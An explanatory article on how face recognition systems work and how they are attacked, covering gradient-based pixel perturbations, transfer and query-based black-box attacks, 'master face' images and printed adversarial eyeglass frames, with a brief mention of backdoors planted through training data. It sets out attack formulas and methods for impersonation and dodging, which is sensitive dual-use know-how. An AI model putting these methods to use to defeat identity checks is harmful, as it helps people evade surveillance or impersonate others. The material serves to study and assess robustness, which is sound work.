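# Adversarial attacks on face recognition and insider tampering with its training pipeline

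## How a face recognition system is built and how it decides

Face recognition software identifies a person, or checks who they claim to be, from a picture of their face. Phones use it to unlock, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces use it to search custody photographs. Nearly all current systems use deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a developer fits to example images.

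A face recognition system sometimes matches the wrong person by mistake. Someone can also cause a wrong match deliberately, by tampering with either the input image or the system itself. Both kinds of tampering act on particular steps of the process, so it helps to know the steps.

### From photograph to decision

Suppose a camera at an office door photographs an employee. A face recognition system usually processes the photograph in five stages, though products differ. In *SoK*, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built twenty complete systems with these stages by combining two face detectors, two liveness checkers and five embedding networks. The dimensions of their systems are typical.

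The system first scales the picture to 640 by 640 pixels and detects the faces in it with a neural network. For each face, the network returns a rectangle around it and five landmarks, such as the centres of the eyes and the corners of the mouth.

Alignment uses ordinary geometry to rotate, scale and shift the face until the landmarks are in standard positions. Le Roux and colleagues put the eyes 30% and 70% of the way across the crop and a third of the way down. The later networks learned from faces in a standard position, so a crooked crop can cause errors in every later step.

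Antispoofing checks that a face is live, to catch presentation attacks, in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a printed photograph, a video on a screen or a mask. A separate network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and produces two scores, "live" and "spoof". Tested alone, AENet, one of the two antispoofers, had an equal error rate of 2.8%, meaning that at the setting where both mistakes are equally common, it got 2.8% of live faces and 2.8% of fakes wrong. It seems to have done far worse inside the assembled system, where Le Roux and colleagues list it as rejecting 96% of clean live faces. Perhaps the crops that reached it there differed from those it had trained on, or the table may contain an error, but either way a good score for one component is weak evidence about the whole system.

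The embedding network then turns the aligned colour crop, which at 112 by 112 pixels holds 37,632 numbers, into 512 numbers called an embedding. None of the 512 stands for anything a person could name, like the length of a nose. The embeddings of two photographs should point in nearly the same direction if they show the same person, and in different directions if they don't.

Last, the matcher compares the new embedding with one that the system stored when the employee enrolled. The common measure is cosine similarity:

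similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their vector lengths makes the score depend only on their directions. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

The calculation is easier to follow with two numbers per face instead of 512. Let the enrolled face be (1, 0) and the match threshold be 0.40. A second photograph of the same person gives (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, so the similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.80 and the system declares a match. A stranger's photograph gives (0.28, 0.96), also of length 1. Its similarity is 0.28, which is below the threshold, so the system does not declare a match.

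### One to one, one to many

The office door uses verification. The employee presents a badge, and the system compares the new face only with the face on file for that badge. In identification, the system compares the new face with every face in a database (the gallery) and returns the best candidates.

UK police forces run around 25,000 face recognition searches a month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its system. A trained user and then an investigating officer look at the candidate matches, and the results count as intelligence, not evidence.

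The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that a system wrongly accepts, so a search produces more false matches as the database grows. At a rate of one in a million, false matches would be rare at a door, but one search through 19 million images of other people would produce about 19. For this reason, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation by the United States standards institute, treats a search's rates of false and missed matches as functions of both the threshold and the number of people enrolled. It also separates two uses. In what NIST calls investigation, the threshold is zero and the system always returns its nearest candidates for a human to examine. In what it calls identification, the threshold is above zero and the system returns only candidates that meet it.

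Face recognisers can be closed-set or open-set. A closed-set recogniser has one output for each person it trained on and picks one of them, so the developer would have to retrain it to add a new employee. An open-set recogniser can handle people who were not in its training data, because it only has to embed their faces and compare the results. Practical systems are open-set. Le Roux and colleagues complain that most earlier studies of tampering with training attacked closed-set classifiers, which limits how far their results apply to real door-entry systems or police searches.

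### What the threshold trades

If an administrator lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25, the stranger who scored 0.28 gets in, which is a false match. If the administrator instead raises it to 0.85, the system rejects the employee's own second photograph, which scored 0.80. This is a false rejection. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Only a better network or better photographs can reduce both.

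The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the algorithm behind the British police searches. The laboratory enrolled about 180,000 images in a gallery, then ran 3,513 "mated" searches for people who were in it and 3,914 "non-mated" searches for people who were not. Any candidate returned by a non-mated search was therefore wrong.

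| Match threshold | Mated searches that missed the right person | Non-mated searches that returned somebody |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 lets the system find 0.8 percentage points more of the people it should find, but the share of searches that wrongly produce a candidate grows twelvefold. At 0.80 the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people overall. Some people look too alike for any threshold to separate them. The volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored against each other in the range usual for one person.

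A match threshold is meaningful only for a particular algorithm, as the National Physical Laboratory warns. Three of the clean networks that Le Roux and colleagues trained had thresholds of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.67, but these can't be ranked by strictness because each network spreads its scores differently. Networks can be compared by fixing the rate of one kind of error and measuring the other on the same photographs. Le Roux and colleagues' MobileFaceNet network rejected 7.3% of genuine pairs when false matches were held to one in 1,000, and 15.3% when they were held to one in 10,000. Those photographs were uncontrolled, and cooperative subjects are easier to match. For a rough comparison, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that an algorithm ranked only 112th on border photographs in NIST's current one-to-one test rejected about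 1.1% of genuine pairs with false matches held to one in a million.

Developers usually pick a threshold using validation data, which are labelled photographs kept out of training. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, did this for a verification system, using validation photographs of people who did not appear in the final test. After delivery, the customer often chooses the threshold. When British police chiefs learned of the demographic differences in September 2024, their national council ordered a higher threshold, a change that involved no retraining. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the share of searches producing potential matches then fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the order the following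 month.

The current threshold is not public. The Home Office states that its operational setting returns the true match in over 99% of searches where there is one to find. On the laboratory's images, that rate would suggest a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, or none. For cameras that scan crowds live, Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that some forces use 0.6, where the National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, and that police can set it lower.

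### How the network learns

Before training, an embedding network cannot tell faces apart. The developer supplies photographs labeled with the identity of the person in each, and a loss, which is a formula that measures the network's error. Training adjusts the weights, one batch of photographs at a time, to reduce the loss. For faces, the loss should pull embeddings of the same person together and push those of different people apart.

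The simplest method is to train the network as a classifier. A temporary last layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, which serves as a rough centre for that person's photographs. The standard "softmax" loss rewards the network when an embedding lies closer to its own centre than to the others. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) point out in *ArcFace* that this loss does little to improve the network further once an embedding is closest to the right centre, even if only narrowly. That is enough to identify people from the training set, but it leaves too little separation between people who weren't in it.

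Their remedy is a margin. Write θ for the angle between an embedding and the correct centre, and θⱼ for its angle to each wrong centre. The ArcFace loss for one photograph is

−log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) / ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

where the scale s is 64 and the margin m is 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees. During training, then, the formula treats every photograph as if it lay 29 degrees farther from its own centre than it does.

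A photograph might lie 30 degrees from the right centre and 60 degrees from a single wrong one. Without the margin, the two scores are 64 × cos 30° = 55.4 and 64 × cos 60° = 32.0. The gap is so large that the loss is practically zero, and the network stops improving on that photograph. With the margin, the first score drops to 33.3, only slightly above the second. The loss is then about 0.24, and training keeps moving the photograph towards the right centre. Two other margin losses apply the penalty differently, with SphereFace multiplying the angle and CosFace subtracting from the cosine.

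The gain in accuracy was modest. Deng and colleagues trained the same network on the same half-million photographs with each loss. On pairs of photographs taken years apart, accuracy rose from 92.33% with plain softmax to 95.15% with ArcFace. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, an easier and widely used test, it rose from 99.08% to 99.53%. They trained their larger model on 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Once training ends, the developer discards the layer of centres and keeps only the part that produces embeddings, a file of 160 or 250 megabytes depending on the network. The file contains no list of the people in the training photographs, which allows the system to enrol anyone.

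### What a team keeps, and who can touch it

All of this leaves a trail of files and databases, and each of them can affect who matches whom. Access rights differ between organisations. In a mid-sized team they commonly look something like this:

| Item | What it holds | Who normally reads it | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Photographs for training, validation and testing | Data and machine-learning engineers; anyone, if the collection is public | Data engineers; the outside publisher or supplier |
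| Labels | Who is in each photograph; live or spoof; positions of landmarks | The same engineers, and annotators | Annotators, often contractors; data engineers |
| Training code | The loss, the preparation of images, the tests | The whole engineering team | Engineers, usually after a colleague's review |
| Dependencies | Software libraries that the code relies on | Anyone, if they are open source | Outside maintainers; the engineer who picks the version |
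| Pretrained weights | Networks that someone has already trained | Engineers; anyone, if public | The publisher; engineers who train them further |
| Release candidates | New models that await testing and approval | Engineers and testers | Automated training jobs; a release manager approves one |
| Thresholds and settings | Match threshold, liveness threshold, length of candidate list | Engineers and system administrators | The vendor at first, the customer's administrators later |
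| Enrolled faces | Embeddings, names, often the original photographs | Operators through searches; database administrators directly | Enrolment staff; database administrators |

In a small company, one engineer may hold most of these rights. The table also shows how much comes from outside. For a master's thesis, Mahmoudifar built a complete verification system without training any network, because the detector, the embedding network and its weights were all ready-made. Deng and colleagues released their refined training data, code, pretrained models and training logs for anyone to use. Le Roux and colleagues even used a function from a public image library for the alignment step in their systems.

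Labels deserve more attention than they usually get. Deng and colleagues found many faces under the wrong name in MegaFace, a public test with a million images in its gallery. After they corrected the set by hand, the same model ranked the right person first in 98.35% of searches, up from 81.03%. Those errors were accidental, but they suggest how much labels can change the score a team uses to decide whether a model is fit for release.

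### Errors on purpose

An attacker aims for one of two errors. Dodging means not being recognised as oneself, as when a banned gambler walks past a casino's cameras unrecognised. Impersonation means being recognised as a particular other person, for instance to open that person's phone. In verification, dodging pushes the score of a genuine pair below the threshold, and impersonation pushes the score of an impostor pair above it. Mahmoudifar sets up his attacks this way, changing only one photograph in each pair. Impersonation is the danger at a locked door, but dodging matters at least as much for a watchlist of wanted people.

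One way to get either result is to alter the input without changing the system itself. The attacker may hold something up to the camera (a presentation attack) or feed a false image into the system behind the camera (an injection attack). *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks on smartphones, likewise treats presentation attacks and digital attacks as separate classes. The alteration can be as crude as a printed photograph or as subtle as an adversarial perturbation, a computed change to the pixels that people may not notice.

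The other way is to alter the system, for example by changing the threshold or swapping an entry in the database of enrolled faces. A subtler method is to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a pattern on a pair of glasses, is in view. The attacker needs access to some item in the table above, directly or through a supplier, and the camera may record nothing unusual until someone wears the glasses.

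An attacker's methods depend on how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's internals and can calculate exactly how each pixel changes the score. A black-box attacker does not, and works from the system's answers or from a similar public model. Le Roux and colleagues use the same two terms to describe control over training. Their black-box attacker can only slip altered examples into the training data, while their white-box attacker also runs the training and can rewrite the loss function. Even a black-box attack in their sense therefore assumes that the attacker can add to the training data, which a stranger with a doctored photograph cannot do.

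"Insider" also has two meanings. In security, it usually means someone with legitimate access to the code, data, models or settings, such as an engineer who can approve a release or a contractor who labels the faces. Le Roux and colleagues use it for an enrolled accomplice, someone who registers in the system while wearing the trigger so that an outsider who later wears the same trigger matches the accomplice's record. The accomplice needs only permission to enrol, not a password or any code, while an insider in the usual sense may never enrol.

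## Small pixel changes that alter a match, from 2013

Someone who cannot access the system's files can still alter its input picture, and the change can be very small. Researchers first learned how small by studying ordinary image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as dogs and cars.

### The first adversarial images

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. Write x for the image, r for the change and l for the wrong label. They wanted to

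minimise ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l

while keeping every value in the picture between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label l.

They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labeled every picture in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 steps that image files usually use.

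Random changes do far less harm than computed ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, yet a network still got 51% right. Computed changes about a sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

The altered digits also fooled networks that weren't used to compute them. Digits altered to fool one network made a smaller network err 20.3% of the time, while somewhat stronger random noise caused it no errors. Digits altered to fool the smaller network made the larger one err only 6.6% of the time. This effect is called transfer, and it later became one of the two main ways to attack a system from outside.

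### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues thought of these images as "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed a simpler explanation, which also led to a much faster attack.

A linear model multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who can change each value by at most ε raises the total most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. If there are n values and the weights have average size m, the total rises by ε × m × n. The effect therefore grows with n, even though the limit on each change stays the same.

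A deep network is not a simple sum, but near any given image it behaves roughly like one. Its gradient supplies the weights of that local sum: for each value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Training already computes gradients to adjust the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method uses the same calculation to adjust the picture:

1. Run the image x through the network and compute the loss J for its correct label.
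2. Compute the gradient of J with respect to every value in the image.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every value by ε in the direction of its sign, without going past black or full brightness.

As a formula,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

With ε = 0.25, this single step made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digits and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%. This ε is large, a quarter of the range from black to white, but people can still read the digits because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

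### Raising the score of a stranger

An open-set face recogniser has no label to get wrong, so the attacker works on the similarity score directly. Let e be the enrolled embedding, f(x′) the embedding of the altered photograph, and

S(x′) = cosine similarity of f(x′) and e

For impersonation, the attacker looks for the x′ with the highest S, and for dodging the one with the lowest, subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. The one-step versions are

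impersonation: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓS)

dodging: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓS)

*RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, instead uses the squared distance between the two embeddings. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2S, so the two forms are equivalent.

Return to the office door, where the stranger scores 0.28 against the employee's record and the threshold is 0.40. The aligned colour crop has 37,632 values. Suppose the entries of the gradient average 0.0002 in size, so that moving a single value all the way from black to full brightness would change the score by only 0.0002. The attacker moves every value by 4/255, each in the helpful direction:

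0.28 + 37,632 × 0.0002 × 4/255 ≈ 0.398

The door stays shut, just. One more step of brightness opens it:

0.28 + 37,632 × 0.0002 × 5/255 ≈ 0.428

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel. With ε = 4/255, the score would typically move up or down by about 0.0006, roughly a two-hundredth of the effect of deliberately chosen signs.

### Where the estimate fails

The same calculation with ε = 25/255 gives a similarity of 1.02, above the maximum possible cosine similarity of 1. The estimate becomes inaccurate well before that point because the gradient describes the network only at the original picture. As the picture changes, the slopes change size and some change sign. Pixel values already at their minimum or maximum also can't move any further in one direction.

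The usual remedy is to take many small steps and compute a fresh gradient at each. This is projected gradient descent, which Madry and colleagues introduced as an attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For impersonation, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = P( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓS(xₜ)) )

where α is a small step size. P is the projection: it pulls any value that has drifted more than ε from the original back to the limit, and keeps every value in the valid range. Madry and colleagues ran the attack many times from random points close to the real image and found that the runs ended at similar maxima. As *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) recounts, they took this as evidence that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. A close relative, the basic iterative method, takes the same repeated steps, and Yang and colleagues found that the two performed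 about equally well on faces.

A benchmark by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the extra steps help. They tested 15 face networks on 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, all from Labeled Faces in the Wild. For each pair, they searched for the smallest ε that changed the decision. The table gives the median for five of the networks, apparently in steps of 1/255.

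| Network | Dodging, one step | Dodging, 20 steps | Impersonation, one step | Impersonation, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1.75 | 1.17 | 2.14 | 1.31 |
| ArcFace | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 1.98 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.94 |
| ResNet50 | 2.64 | 1.59 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 2.02 | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

For dodging on ResNet50, the single-step attack needed an ε two-thirds larger than the repeated-step attack. The straight-line estimate therefore produced a working attack, but one far from the best.

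All these numbers are smaller than the 5/255 in the office example. Across the 15 networks, the median for repeated steps was never above 1.78. Some medians are below one brightness level, and an ordinary image file would have to round such a change up to one level or down to zero. High accuracy did not protect a network, as ArcFace was vulnerable despite getting 99.5% of ordinary pairs right. Yang and colleagues found that larger networks were somewhat harder to fool and that the choice of training loss mattered less.

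They also write that impersonation is harder than dodging, but most of their own white-box results show the opposite. With repeated steps, impersonation needed the smaller change on 14 of the 15 networks. The threshold is probably part of the reason. They set each one to give the best accuracy on an equal mix of matching and non-matching pairs, which for ArcFace is a cosine similarity of about 0.28. A door system set to allow only one false match in a million would normally need a higher threshold, which would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

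### Why such changes exist

Researchers still disagree about why networks react to changes that people ignore. The early idea that adversarial images lie in isolated pockets has the least support. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the direction of the gradient signs and found wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews other work that also found dense regions of adversarial images. Isolated pockets would also make it hard to explain why an image that fools one network can fool another, because two separately trained networks would need to have their rare flaws in the same places.

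If local linearity is the cause, transfer is easier to understand, because networks that learn the same task end up with similar local weights, and a change that fools one tends to fool the other. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by computing altered digits on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models. When both the deep network and a plain linear classifier were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, a strongly non-linear model whose units respond only near particular points, agreement was 54.3%. This model got 55.4% of the altered digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. However, it was poor at recognising ordinary images, and attempts to train deeper versions did not go well.

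The strict version of the linear account conflicts with a finding in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which gives a way to compute exactly where a network switches from one linear piece to the next along a line. An image and its altered version lay on different pieces, with more switches along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, so the network is not linear between the two images. It may still be linear enough for the slopes at the original image to give a useful direction, which is all the attack needs. The gap between one step and twenty in Yang and colleagues' results fits that weaker claim.

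A later explanation is that networks use patterns in photographs that help to tell categories apart but that people don't use, perhaps because they are too faint. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them. On this view, an adversarial perturbation changes the faint patterns and leaves alone the ones that people look at. Ilyas and colleagues tested this in 2019. They altered training images towards a wrong category, labelled them with that category, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, all the labels looked wrong, yet the new network classified unaltered photographs far better than chance, which it could have learned to do only from the faint patterns.

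These two accounts can both be true. Linearity explains how tiny changes to many pixels add up, and the faint patterns explain why the network responds to changes in those directions. If the faint patterns help a face recognition network tell people apart, training it to ignore them may make it somewhat less accurate.

### Attacking without the internals

Everything so far needs the gradient, and therefore the model's weights. A black-box attacker has two ways round this.

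The first is to compute the altered image on a substitute, such as a public face network, and hope that it transfers to the target. Yang and colleagues used each of their 15 networks in turn as the substitute for attacks on the others, with ε raised to 8 brightness steps. Images computed on one network fooled others with related architectures or similar training losses. Small networks built for phones were easy to fool. Images computed on FaceNet, which differs from most of the others in both architecture and loss, transferred worst.

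They also noticed that different face networks rely on different parts of the face, so an image computed on one network may concentrate its changes in regions the other barely uses. They therefore covered small squares around landmarks such as the eyes and nose while computing the gradient, using new positions at every step. This made the changes depend less on any single region, and they transferred better between networks.

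Yang and colleagues used this method, with four public networks as substitutes, to attack two commercial services whose workings they didn't know. Against Microsoft's, 76.7% of dodging attempts and 65.0% of impersonation attempts succeeded. Tencent's resisted the attacks better, but they still didn't consider it reliable. Impersonation was harder than dodging here. They chose the services' thresholds themselves, again for best accuracy on an equal mix of pairs, so a customer with a stricter setting would have faced fewer false matches. The figures also apply only to the services as they were in 2020, since a vendor can replace its model at any time.

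The second way is to query the target repeatedly and learn from its answers. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, assumed the target gives the least informative answer, "same person" or "different person" with no score. A small change to the picture usually doesn't change that answer, so the attacker has no gradient to follow.

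They solved this by searching backwards. For impersonation, the search starts from the victim's photograph, which already matches, and moves step by step towards the attacker's photograph. It keeps a step only if the system still reports a match. The final picture looks like the attacker but still matches the victim. For dodging, the search can start from random noise.

Steps in purely random directions would be far too slow, because in a space with tens of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly at right angles to the one that leads back to the attacker's photograph. Dong and colleagues proved that the chance of an improvement shrinks at least as fast as the square of the number of dimensions grows. So they tilted every step towards the attacker's photograph. They also searched over a coarse grid of 45 by 45 points in three colours, which they enlarged to full size,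 and favoured directions that had worked before.

On each of two datasets they ran 500 pairs for dodging and 500 for impersonation against three networks. Because the search starts from a picture that already gives the wrong answer, every attack "succeeds", and the useful measure is how much the final picture differs from the original. These are the averages for impersonation against ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, converted from mean squared error into steps of brightness:

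| Queries | New method | Earlier boundary attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 36.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The new method needs fewer queries. With no limit on queries, the older method, a random walk along the boundary between the two answers, gets nearly as close.

Dong and colleagues then tried the attack on a face verification service run by Tencent, using ten pairs of photographs, at most 10,000 queries per pair, and a match threshold of 90. The average change was about 13 steps of brightness, eight times as much as for ArcFace with the same number of queries. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable average, but the gap suggests that an attack can look more effective on a public network than it is on a commercial service. A provider could also detect this attack by counting the thousands of requests for nearly the same pair, whereas an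 attack prepared on a substitute network can send a single image.

### One picture that matches many people

An image altered to match the victim may still match the attacker. *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2024) reports that earlier impersonation attacks commonly produced such double matches when the attacker had no access to the target model. An attacker on a watchlist could then be admitted as the victim but still trigger an alert under their own identity.

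One embedding can match two people who don't match each other. Suppose one person's embedding is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1). The two score 0 against each other, below a match threshold of 0.40. An embedding halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.71 against both, far above the threshold.

The effect is surprisingly strong in larger groups. If the members of a large group score about 0.20 against each other on average, the centre of the group scores about √0.20, or 0.45, against a typical member. At a threshold of 0.40, the centre therefore matches most members, even though two typical members do not match each other.

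Nazari, Branco and Jourdan (2023), in *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems*, define a "DodgePersonation" attack by two lists: the people the pictures should match and the people they should not. Ordinary impersonation has one name on the first list, and ordinary dodging has one name on the second. A "master face" attack has thousands of names on the first list and none on the second.

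The method sorts the embeddings on the first list into clusters. For each cluster, a search that imitates natural selection looks for a point close to as many members as possible and far from everyone on the second list. Finally, the attacker takes any photograph and uses repeated gradient steps to move its embedding towards that point. This needs full access to the network. The attack targeted FaceNet, and the main test used a photograph of Albert Einstein.

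Nine altered copies of one picture together matched 58.5% of the 5,749 people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, and nine copies of a second picture of Einstein matched 57.27%. The best earlier method, which used a generative network to invent nine faces, had matched 43.82%. With 80 altered copies, the share passed 90%. The attack also worked on people not known in advance. Ten pictures computed from 2,500 people matched 60.2% of those people and 56.9% of another 2,500.

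Nazari and colleagues set the threshold for a false match rate of one in 1,000, but they estimated it from only 1,100 pairs of different people, so the threshold rests on about one false match. A stricter and better-measured threshold would probably lower the coverage. They tested no other network and left printed versions for later work.

Matching many people while avoiding many others worked less well. With 2,500 names on each list, ten pictures matched about 51% of the people they were meant to match and about 43% of those they were meant to avoid. Nazari and colleagues call this excellent, but the two rates are close. In a smaller test, requiring a 3% wider distance from the people to be avoided cut unwanted matches from 30.2% to 3.0%, but also cut wanted matches from 54.7% to 42.3%.

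### How visible is "imperceptible"?

Papers on these attacks often call the changes imperceptible. The limit ε caps the change to any single pixel value. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier shouldn't react to changes too small for an 8-bit image to store, which gives ε a natural reference point. Most attacks on faces exceed it, if only by a few 8-bit steps.

*Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), lists four other common measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) converts the mean squared error to decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change. The structural similarity index compares brightness, contrast and structure. LPIPS compares two images by the features that a neural network finds in them, and the Fréchet inception distance compares whole collections of images in a similar way.

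PSNR makes the experiments above roughly comparable. A fall of 6 decibels means that the typical change has doubled.

| Change | Typical size, in steps of 255 | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, ArcFace, 100,000 queries | 0.9 | 49 dB |
| Szegedy and colleagues, AlexNet | 1.7 | 44 dB |
| The stranger at the office door, ε = 5/255 | 5 | 34 dB |
| Yang and colleagues, transfer, ε = 8/255 | up to 8 | 30 dB or more |
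| Dong and colleagues, Tencent's service | 13 | 26 dB |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, digits, ε = 0.25 | 64 | 12 dB |

The changes at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of about 70. PSNR doesn't measure where in the image a change falls, even though the same error is easier to see on a smooth cheek than in hair.

For faces, the evidence that people can't see the changes is thin. Yang and colleagues write that adversarial images are "usually assumed" to look the same as the originals. Dong and colleagues judge by their own example pictures, and for Tencent's service they say only that their results look closer to the originals than the older methods' do. Nazari and colleagues write that their nine Einstein pictures would appear identical to a casual observer, but they give no value of ε in the main text. As printed, their algorithm limits each change relative to the current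 picture rather than the original, so the total change would have no limit, though this may be a notation error. None of the three teams describes showing the pictures to viewers and asking what they noticed.

The visibility of the changes matters more when a person will see the image. No one checks the image when a phone unlocks by face recognition, so even an obvious pattern of coloured specks could pass if the software accepts it. In one of Nazari and colleagues' scenarios, a wanted person applies for a licence online with a photograph that the software matches to someone else, but a clerk who opens the file should still see the applicant's own face.

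## Attacks carried out in front of a camera, from 2016

A door camera takes its own picture, so someone standing in front of it can't edit the photograph as the licence applicant could before uploading it. They can change only what the camera sees, such as their face, their glasses or the light.

### How a pattern gets lost

The stranger at the office door might print a pattern computed on an image file and wear it. Printers cannot produce every colour a screen can, and they shift many of those they do produce. The room's lighting tints the print, and the camera adds blur and noise. The alignment step then rotates and rescales the photograph, so each pixel in the crop mixes several pixels of the original.

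In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured part of this loss in *Accessorize to a Crime*. In image files, changes averaging 1.7 brightness steps per pixel fooled a face network every time, but printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 steps, about 13 times as much.

Blur and misalignment probably weaken an attack more than random noise, which mostly cancels out. Suppose the most effective changes to four neighbouring pixels are +5, −5, +5 and −5. Blur averages them to roughly zero. If the crop is one pixel off, each +5 falls where a −5 was needed, and the pattern lowers the score it was supposed to raise.

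The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for ordinary image classifiers. The attacker simulates the changes that the picture may undergo and looks for a pattern that works well on average over all of them. For impersonation, with S again the similarity to the victim's enrolled face, the attacker chooses the change r to

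maximise E[ S(t(x + r)) ]

where t is a random change of angle, distance, light or noise, and E is the average over many such changes. At every step, the attacker draws a batch of simulated changes, computes the gradient for each, and moves the pattern along the average gradient. Adjustments that help in only one pose tend to cancel, while those that help in most poses add up.

Here are invented scores for two patterns at the office door, where the threshold is 0.40:

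| Pattern | Facing the camera | Head turned left | Head turned right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

An attack computed on a single frontal photograph can produce a pattern that fails as soon as the wearer turns. Averaging over many simulated conditions, such as different head angles, favors a pattern that works across them. The method protects the pattern only against the kinds of variation the attacker simulated, and it usually needs larger, more visible changes than an attack on an image file. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* extended the method to solid objects by treating the rendering of a 3D model as another transformation, and produced objects that fooled classifiers from many viewpoints.

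### Printed eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had used a simpler form of the same idea two years earlier. They confined the pattern to the front of a pair of glasses, which covered about 6% of the face image, and computed it over a whole set of photographs of the wearer. At each step they also shifted and tilted the frames slightly. For impersonation, they minimised

Σ loss(x + r, target) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r)

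The sum runs over the photographs x. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a low value means smooth patches that survive blur. NPS, the non-printability score, is high for colours the printer can't make. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ balance the three aims. For dodging, the attack raises the loss for the wearer's own name instead.

Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about 22 cents each to print. They attacked two networks whose internals they knew. One was trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers. In each session, they took 30 to 50 photographs at a fixed distance in a windowless room, while the wearer kept a neutral expression and varied their pose slightly.

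| Wearer | People the network knew | Dodging | Person impersonated | Impersonation | Impersonation with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| B | 10 | 97.2% | Wearer C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| C | 10 | 80.0% | Clive Owen | 16.1% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

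The last column counts only photographs in which the network's confidence passed a threshold that an operator might set. Wearer C's first frames never fooled the ten-person network, so he needed a pair covering 10% of the image. He was the only person wearing glasses in that network's training photographs, so it may have learned to associate glasses with him.

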